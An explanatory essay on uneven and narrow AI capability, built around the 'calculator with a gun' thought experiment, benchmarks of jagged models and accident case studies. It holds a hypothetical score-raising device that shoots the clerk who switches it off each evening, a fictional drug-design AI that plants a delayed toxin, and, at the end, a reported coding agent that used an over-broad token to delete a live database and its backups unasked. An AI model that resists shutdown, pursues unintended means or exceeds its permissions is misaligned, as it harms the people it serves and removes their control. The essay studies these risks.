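# Can a Narrow or Erratic AI System Be Dangerous? Uneven Capability and the Calculator with a Gun

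## The calculator with a gun: the example and its two readings

The calculator with a gun is a thought experiment about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, a device is better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, such as read a sentence, recognise a face or plan a trip to the shops. Somebody has wired the device to a loaded gun in a room with people in it, so that what the device does can pull the trigger.

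A calculator with a gun would be dangerous even though it is stupid at everything except arithmetic. The example is a reply to the common inference that an AI system that makes a childish mistake must be stupid in most ways and therefore harmless. The origin of the phrase is unknown.

The calculator half of the example is ordinary fact. *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, from The Conversation, remarks that nobody today would pit the best human mind against a cheap pocket calculator at long division. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, from AI Myths, uses the same fact to question talk of superintelligent machines. If "superintelligence" meant only exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator would already qualify, yet such tools are typically useless for any other task, and a small change in the rules can defeat them. This is a fair point about the word, but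 it doesn't settle whether such tools are safe, and AI Myths itself refers to very real dangers in today's AI.

### From "stupid" to "harmless"

*The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, is a reply to someone who had argued that an AI with goals its programmers never intended would be faulty and therefore not dangerous. The post describes a factory owner who casually tells his foreman to improve efficiency, then finds him planning to conquer the country for the sake of paperclips. The owner can conclude that the foreman is an idiot who will get nowhere, but he can't conclude the same about a superintelligent AI with that plan, because the AI may understand exactly what he meant and follow its program anyway.

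The calculator example makes a more modest point. Unlike the AI in the post, which only looks stupid, the calculator really is stupid in most ways. It serves as a counterexample. If a single possible system is stupid in most ways and also dangerous, then "stupid in most ways" does not imply "harmless". This doesn't show that such systems are common, so the inference could still be a decent rule of thumb. But most calculators are harmless because they aren't connected to anything they could do damage with, not because they are bad at conversation.

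A system's capability profile is how well it does in each domain, listed separately instead of summed into one number. Its access is what it can affect through the tools, permissions, machinery or weapons connected to it. Calling a system "stupid in most ways" describes its profile, but whether it is harmless also depends on its access.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, comes close to the whole example. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, draws capability profiles as wheels with twenty spokes, one for each domain, and a grey circle to mark human performance. His imagined superintelligence reaches beyond the circle on all but three spokes. A system that reaches beyond it on only one or a few he names a "savant", and his examples are a protein-folding predictor and a pocket calculator. (Real systems need not be so tidy. *The Problem*, an essay on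 the prospects of advanced AI, predicts that weak AIs will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills".)

He then separates the "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it alters the world. An intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything is like a patient with locked-in syndrome, and it can't hurt anybody however clever or malevolent it is. At the other extreme, an asteroid large enough to kill off the dinosaurs has no intelligence at all. Sotos observes that Stalin's brain was not superintelligent either, but that it could kill a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus and could not have done so in Switzerland.

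The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reached much the same view while writing about the chatbots of 2023. He argues in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the critical variable is often power, which tends to come down to access, and that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could in principle destroy the world. His near-term worry was what he called "mediocre AI", unreliable software that very many people used and that companies were connecting to everything else.

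Sotos also offers a formula. Suppose *N* independent actors each have the means to end civilisation, and each does so in any given year with probability *P*. The median lifetime of the civilisation, in years, is then

ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to do it, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the result is 231 years. One more actor with the same *P*, human or machine, shortens that by 28 days. The formula has no term for intelligence. Any actor with access counts towards *N*, and beyond that only its *P* matters.

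This illustrates the case for access well, but the 28-day figure assumes that the newcomer has the same *P* as everyone else. Sotos also considers a machine with a much higher *P*, 5% per year, and calculates that its arrival is equivalent to adding 50,000 such biologists. In his formula, that lowers the median from 231 years to about 13. (He replies that 50,000 more such humans are more likely than the machine and would come sooner.) So the central system's internal workings can matter a great deal, even when access stays the same.

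A system's access can also change. Marcus mentions a language model that used its skill with words to gain a little access, by tricking a person into solving a captcha, one of the small puzzles websites use to keep software out. The calculator example leaves out this complication, since a calculator can't persuade anyone and a human supplies the gun. A sceptic may complain that the example therefore proves only that guns are dangerous, and on one reading of it the sceptic is mostly right.

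### The gun goes off by mistake

In the error reading, the calculator has no goal and only turns keystrokes into digits. Whoever installed the wire tested it with positive numbers and never noticed that a minus sign on the display sends a current to the trigger. When a clerk subtracts a larger number from a smaller one, the calculator displays the correct answer and the gun fires.

A 2015 essay on the website Edge called this kind of error "artificial stupidity". As long as people write programs, they will sometimes leave out an important safeguard, and computers can then do damage, much as a trader with "fat fingers" can accidentally place a gigantic order. The essay also describes fears of a computer takeover as premature. The two opinions are consistent, because the error reading doesn't require a machine with ambitions and hardly requires AI.

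On the error reading, the danger hardly depends on the calculator's arithmetic either. An armed doorbell would pose the same danger, and a calculator that got its sums wrong would be no safer. But skill at arithmetic may explain how the calculator came to have a gun. *Computers' Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous* (Mind Matters, 2019) starts from famous computer victories, such as Deep Blue's over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and Watson's on the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, and locates the danger in people who think computers are smarter than they are. Someone who has watched a machine do flawless sums may trust it with an unrelated job. On the error reading, the calculator's skill contributes to the shot only through that misplaced trust.

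### The gun goes off because firing pays

On the score reading, the device chooses its actions to raise its score, and firing the gun raises it. Suppose it earns a point for every sum it completes. Sums arrive day and night, but a clerk switches the device off each evening. If it shoots the clerk, it runs all night and completes more sums.

An ordinary calculator can't do this. It would need a score to raise, an action space (the set of actions a system can choose between) that includes "fire", and some way of learning which actions raise the score. It has no score, each sequence of keystrokes fixes what it displays, and nothing that happens afterwards changes how it will answer next time. *Physical AI* (2026) defines a physical agent in similar terms, as a goal-directed unit that selects actions, carries them out through its embodiment, and adjusts its later behaviour using feedback from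 their effects. A calculator wired to a gun has an embodiment of sorts but lacks most of the rest.

The learning can be very simple. The device might have three actions: answer, wait and fire. After each action, it records the points it earns over the following day, and it keeps an average of those records for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but occasionally it picks one at random. Firing ends up with the highest average, so the device usually fires. This takes only arithmetic, so the device needs no knowledge of guns, clerks or death.

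However, the device has no average for "fire" until it has fired. Its first shot is therefore a random trial, which looks just like an error to the people in the room. The score explains only why the device fires again. For the first shot to be purposeful, someone has to let the device practise in a simulation that contains a gun and a clerk, or build in enough knowledge of the world for it to work out what firing would do. That knowledge goes well beyond arithmetic, which gives readers good reason to suspect that the score reading assumes a second ability.

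*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tries to make the distinction between the two kinds of system exact. It describes a "device" directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, to compute from behaviour alone the probability that a system is one or the other, and illustrates this with an object moving around a toy grid. A pocket calculator's mapping fully predicts its behaviour, so describing it as trying to achieve something adds nothing to the prediction.

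*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a test that is easier to imagine carrying out. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose we change the set-up so that firing lowers the score. The score-raising device fires a few more times, its average for "fire" drops, and it stops. The calculator with the badly placed wire goes on firing at every minus sign. A system that its builders froze after it had learned won't adapt to the new set-up either, even though the old score shaped everything it does. For such a system, we have to consider how it would have adapted if the set-up had been different while it was learning.

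Not everyone accepts that there is a sharp line between agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents while others refuse to. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and asks what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can even in principle be told apart by their behaviour, since there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Even the pocket calculator could be described as trying to get correct answers.

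Whatever label one prefers, a machine whose shots depend on how shooting affects its score differs in practice from one whose shots don't. Repairing the wire stops the calculator. To stop the score-raising device, one can take away the gun or change the score, but a new score may favour some other action that nobody has thought of.

### What the score stands for

The purpose of a system is what the people who built it or use it want from it. The clerk's employer wanted the office's sums done, not points. The points are a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for the purpose because a machine can't measure what an employer has in mind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, find the same gap in everyday software, where algorithms often "predict one thing, while hoping for another". A recommender system, for instance, predicts clicks in the hope of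 identifying preferences, but people can click mindlessly.

Optimisation is choosing or adjusting actions so that a score goes up. An unintended means is a way of raising the score that optimisation finds but the people in charge did not foresee or want. Shooting the clerk is a crude example. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* contains a subtler one, also fictional, in which a drug company gives its compound-designing algorithms the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". They produce a drug that prevents cancer very well and comes into universal use. Years later, a molecular clock inside the drug releases a deadly toxin, which serves the goal because dead people do not get cancer. The algorithms are excellent at chemistry, but the story works only if they can also foresee the drug's universal use and plan years ahead, so the worry about a second ability applies here too.

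None of this requires malice. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls it a myth that a machine would need consciousness or emotions to be a threat. *Poorly aimed death rays*, another LessWrong post, argues that people focus too much on whether an AI "wants" things and too little on how powerful optimisation is when someone has aimed it slightly wrong. The calculator illustrates this well because it has no wants. But a story can fit the idea well and still be untrue. In June 2023 many people shared a report of a "rogue AI drone", which would have been a real calculator with a gun. According to PJ Media's *Surprised by Peril* (2023), the Royal Aeronautical Society said it was a hypothetical "thought experiment".

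A commenter under the LessWrong post about the foreman raised a more practical objection. An AI that runs a paperclip factory doesn't need to know how to defend itself against shutdown, so its builders can leave that out, and with fewer functions there is less to go wrong. This is sensible as a point about action spaces, since a device that can't fire a gun can't learn that firing is rewarded. But it depends on the builders knowing which of the actions they do include are dangerous, and on nobody giving the system new actions later.

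The example alone doesn't show how much of this applies to real systems. That depends partly on whether one strength is enough to do serious harm, or whether the device always needs other abilities or a person to supply them. It also depends on whether a proxy objective would really lead a system to pull the trigger, when many other actions also raise its score. Finally, a device this poor at everything else would presumably bungle much of what it tried, and it is unclear whether that would protect the people in the room or make the gun more likely to go off by mistake.

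## Narrow, uneven and erratic: three different shortcomings

People who call an AI system "stupid in most ways" may mean that it is narrow, uneven or erratic. A narrow system can do only one kind of task. An uneven system, which many writers call jagged, does many kinds of task, some far better than people and some far worse. An erratic system succeeds and fails at the same kind of task in ways its users can't predict. Today's chatbots aren't narrow like the calculator with a gun, so what is true of the calculator may not be true of them.

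A chess engine is the standard example of a narrow system. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Deep Blue played chess better than any human but couldn't move the pieces on a physical board. Within chess, its ability was even and its play was reliably strong.

The usual example of unevenness contrasts success in a mathematics contest with failure on an everyday question. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high-school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. The Indian Express reported both events in April 2026 but doesn't say that the same systems were involved,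 so the contrast could be between different systems rather than within one. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a clearer example, because *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave that one system full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

GPT-5 is also erratic on at least one everyday question. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked it ten times, in identical words, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It chose "drive" seven times and "walk" three times.

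By these definitions a system can't be both narrow and uneven, because a narrow system does one kind of task and an uneven one does many. Either kind of system can be erratic or steady. For example, an image classifier is narrow, and The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes one that classified random static as a robin with more than 99.5% certainty. An office temp who is average at everything, but whose work depends on how well he slept, is erratic without being narrow or uneven.

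### The car-wash question

The car-wash question separates steady failures from erratic ones unusually well because many people have tried it on many models. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began with a user of the social network Mastodon, who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed. All four answered "walk", but the right answer is "drive", because the car has to be there.

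Wunderlich, who writes for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, made 53 models choose between the two answers. On a single attempt, 11 chose correctly. He then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right on some runs, and 33 were wrong on all ten.

Those 33 look uneven without being erratic, and other tests also found errors so consistent that anyone who knew about them could predict them. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings of the question, and six of the models preferred "walk" on all six phrasings. In chorrocks's later retest, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, four successive GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word when their "thinking" mode was off.

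Ten runs are too few, however, to show that a model *never* gets the answer right. A model that is right one time in ten will give ten wrong answers in a row about 35% of the time. One of the 33, Perplexity's Sonar, had answered "drive" in the single-run test, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Results also depend on the set-up. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was right once in Wunderlich's ten runs, but it favoured "drive" on all six phrasings in *The Model Says Walk*, which put the car wash 100 metres away and measured how strongly each model leaned towards either answer.

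Wunderlich also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". He concludes that GPT-5, with seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. I wouldn't lean on that comparison: -- 

it sets a share of people against a share of one system's attempts. If each person would give the same answer every time, then nobody in that crowd is erratic, although more than a quarter of them are wrong. The poll put the question to each person once, so it can't tell us.

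Whether a failure counts as erratic also depends on how finely the user sorts tasks into kinds. Someone who classes the car-wash question as an errand sees a model that handles most errands well and then fails one without warning. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) identifies a narrower category, finding that models go wrong when a question contains an eye-catching number and leaves a physical requirement unstated. A user who knows this can watch for such questions and treat as a known weak spot what had looked erratic. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted in The Straits Times, compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. The wobbly planks are much less dangerous to people who know where they are.

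The newest models do better on the original question. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, and its successor Claude Opus 4.8 was right in the single run that Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* records. But a developer can train a model on a famous question, deliberately or not, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase their questions or use similar ones.

Wu and colleagues did roughly that. They wrote 1,145 questions with the same kind of trap, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and tested 12 models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight of the 12 scored below 30%. The researchers kept the questions that made a strong model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But they do show that the weakness persisted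 beyond the famous example, at least in models from before OpenAI's September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra.

The models often had the relevant knowledge. When Wu and colleagues removed the planning task and asked only about the underlying fact, many models that had fallen for the trap answered correctly. Some had even identified the problem during the task and continued anyway. So a childish mistake may not mean that a system lacks the relevant knowledge, and rewording the task may be enough to prevent the mistake.

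### How "jagged" came into use

In 1988, before the term "jaggedness" was in use, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*).

The term "jagged" comes from a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues about an experiment on 758 consultants. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), consultants who used a language model did much better on tasks within the model's ability, but worse on a task of similar difficulty outside it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of the model's ability a "jagged technological frontier".

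Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. His example was a leading model that got the answer wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is the bigger number. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, has traced what followed. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before. By April 2025 Mollick was writing of "Jagged AGI", in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, to describe models that were superhuman in many areas but too unreliable to use without human expertise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the board.)

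Karpathy added that "it's not always obvious which is which", meaning which tasks will work and which will fail. "Jagged" therefore covers both unevenness and the user's inability to predict it. The two are worth separating because a tool can be uneven in predictable ways. For example, everyone knows that a can opener is useless for driving nails.

### Minds on a single line

The inference from "it made a childish mistake" to "it is stupid in most ways" depends on ranking every mind on one line, from less intelligent to more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. It places chess programs near the bottom of the line, humans above them, and superintelligence at the top. Under this model, one mistake that no human would make is enough to place a system below us.

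Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. Getting a single number requires dividing tasks into types and giving each type a weight. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary, because another set of weights will be about as plausible and give a very different result.

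They call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it differs. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI system's is stranger than either. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising errors, sometimes within the same domain. Humans have blind spots too, but we don't take our susceptibility to optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence.

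Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that exceed people in some respects and fall well short of them in others. Schneider includes chatbots among them, as systems more general than a chess program but with deficits that normal adults don't have. She warns that anyone waiting for AI to become just like us before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the human label "savant", because of the stereotypes attached to it.)

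Stuart Armstrong raised a related doubt in a 2014 LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He wrote that researchers had expected general intelligence since the 1950s but had instead produced programs that won at chess or quiz shows and could do little else. He suggested that it might be very hard to build one system that performs well across many domains. That part of his argument has held up poorly, since chatbots now do many kinds of task. He still thought general intelligence was possible and the most worrying kind, but suggested that a system with a bare minimum of it and one overwhelming strength might be more dangerous.

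His point about people has held up better. Psychologists use *g*, for general intelligence, to describe how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Armstrong reads this as a correlation between specialised abilities that happen to be in the same brain, and sees no reason why an AI's abilities must correlate in the same way.

### What the line gets right

The correlation in people is real, however, and AI systems show something like it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many abilities of AI models rose with the computing power used to train them. Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning fell for fewer of the study's traps, so even a silly mistake is some evidence of a model's overall level.

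Generalists can also be formidable. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai pointed out that humans took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any specialised intelligence for them, which would need explaining if specialists always did far better than generalists. Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is very specialised, and that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot.

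Progress in AI has since provided evidence for Wei Dai's side. A single language model can now translate, summarise and write code, which used to require separate tools. Morris and colleagues mention an early step, OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, which did well on complex language tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. It was also unreliable at simple arithmetic, so its abilities were still uneven despite its general training.

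Both sides can be right, because they make different comparisons. Large giraffes have longer necks and longer legs than small giraffes, so one number for size ranks giraffes quite well, but all giraffes have odd proportions by human standards. AI models seem to follow the same pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated several models' abilities on eight dimensions and found profiles with broadly the same shape at different overall levels.

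A single scale is therefore useful for ranking models against each other. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, ranks models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For example, the index can separate Claude 3 Opus from the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out on the same day and so can't be ranked by release date. *Frontier Lag* acknowledges that any single number loses information about a model's capability profile. This loss matters much more when we compare a model with a person.

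### Scores by domain

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the clearest numbers for such a comparison. They take ten domains from a leading psychological theory of human abilities and assign ten points to each, so a well-educated adult proficient in all of them would score 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
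| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every row, so any choice of weights will put it level or ahead. Comparing GPT-5 with the adult is much harder because the result depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 97% (29 of 30 points) if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, but 35% (21 of 60) if only the six domains from working memory to speed counted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this arbitrariness.

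Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights in particular, and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that the total score could mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also describe how developers work around the lack of long-term memory by feeding a model very long documents or letting it search a database, which can make the model look more capable than it is.

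The table also caps each domain at ten points, so a system earns nothing extra for being better than a proficient adult. A pocket calculator could earn at most three points, two for arithmetic and one for speed with numbers, and it would lose some of those because it can't read word problems. The scores are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't show the kind of superhuman strength that the thought experiment is about.

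GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no scores for later models on their project's website. The more recent *Using profiles of cognitive capability* (August 2026) lists language, social cognition and semantic memory (memory for facts and meanings) among the strongest dimensions. The weakest include planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). Advice to walk to a car wash fits that pattern. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an AI safety report that lists similar weaknesses, including some forms of counting, spatial reasoning and recovering from errors in longer tasks. Robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though self-driving cars are an exception.

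Any such list goes out of date quickly. In April 2026 The Indian Express reported that leading systems failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions that untrained people can solve. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's memory-management features. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* sensibly recommends retesting any finding that AI can't do something whenever a new model appears. Any safety argument that rests on a particular weakness should be rechecked then too.

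### Uneven compared with what?

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A raw score on a mathematics contest and a raw score on visual puzzles have no common unit, so neither is higher than the other in any useful sense. Human performance supplies the unit. For each task, Morris and colleagues compute

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation,

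and cut off any value beyond 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these *z* values across all tasks. A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, gets an index of zero.

In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 13.2 on a mathematics contest where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so its *z* is 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scores 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, so its *z* is −1.02. The resulting index is 1.50, and it drops to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, the model's successor, mostly because the newer model is much better at the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration.

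The index also depends heavily on which humans serve as the baseline. The mathematics average comes from people good enough to enter the contest. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably hit the ceiling of 3, and its index would rise to about 2 without any change in Gemini itself. Humans would also look jagged if another species were the baseline. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that we can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation.

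So unevenness is a comparison, though it rests on facts about the system. Which tasks GPT-5 can do doesn't depend on the observer, and neither does its giving different answers to the same question. Human judgment comes in only when we call the tasks it fails "easy" and the ones it completes "hard".

For safety, comparing AI systems with humans is still right, because people use that comparison when they decide what to trust or fear. Morris and colleagues worry about users who see a model's peaks and overestimate its abilities elsewhere. People who reply that "it can't even work out that the car has to be there" make the opposite mistake. That failure would be fair evidence that a person had no talent for olympiad mathematics, but an AI system can fail this way and still have that talent. It may also fail this way and still have a talent that does harm.

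## Harm from simple machines that were given control

Accident investigators have described several real machines that fit the reading of the calculator example in which the gun goes off by mistake, and the best documented ones contain no AI.

### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 other people. A Patriot anti-missile battery stationed nearby to protect the air base never fired.

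The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's computer. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot's radar scans the sky until it picks up something that looks like a Scud. The computer then predicts where the object will be a moment later and marks out a region there called the range gate. If the radar finds the object inside the gate, the system keeps tracking it and can fire. It ignores anything outside the gate.

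The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and on the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. But its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100… and never ends, just as a third never ends in decimal, so the computer cut it short. GAO's figures imply that this lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, or roughly one part in a million.

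After 100 hours, the clock had ticked 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud flies hundreds of metres in that time. GAO lists how far the range gate drifted:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
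| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the gate had shifted so far that the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate was five times further off than that. (The distances assume a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be about 575 metres. GAO also doesn't explain why the error failed to cancel out when the computer compared one clock reading with another.)

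The Patriot's designers expected it to fight aircraft flying over Europe at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move on after a few hours. In the Gulf, it stood still for days and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders refused because they feared a recorder might shut the system down.

On 11 February the Israeli data reached the Army's Patriot office and showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that nobody else ran the system for that long. They wrote a correction but never used the data to work out when a battery would stop tracking Scuds. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran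 on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times (1991), citing Army documents, reported that it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on the 24th.

The Patriot did harm by failing to fire. Removing the weapon, the obvious remedy for a calculator with a gun, would not have helped the soldiers in the barracks, who were relying on it to work. However, GAO doesn't claim that a Patriot would have hit this particular Scud, so we can't say how many of the 28 would have lived if the clock had been right.

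### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its program SMARS did nothing but split customers' orders into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes how SMARS lost the company more than $460 million in one morning.

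SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked that the eighth had it.

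On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted bets of $3.5 billion on some shares rising and $3.15 billion on others falling. Its trading also moved prices, so some other investors got worse deals.

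Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could stop SMARS. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

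The SEC said the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### A sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the plane feel like the older models, so that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

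On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. After the pilots retracted the wing flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain used a switch to bring it back up, but this also reset MCAS, which could push again five seconds later. After several minutes of this, he handed control to the first officer, who didn't use the switch for long enough each time. Eventually even a pull of 103 pounds (46 kg) on the control column couldn't hold the aircraft up, and all 189 people on board died. False sensor readings also preceded the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

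The pilots could have stopped MCAS by flipping the switches that cut off electric power to the tail adjustment. A different Lion Air crew had done so the night before, in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their captain left both the tail problem and the switches out of his written report. The next morning's pilots had never read about MCAS, because Boeing hadn't put it in their manuals. A software mistake had also disabled the warning that should have appeared when the two sensors gave different readings.

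Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly within three seconds. In its simulator tests, unwanted MCAS commands moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration.

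### Nine seconds at PocketOS

AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, have since caused similar accidents. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by itself, using an access token that was meant for one limited function but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but with a single command it deleted a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups.

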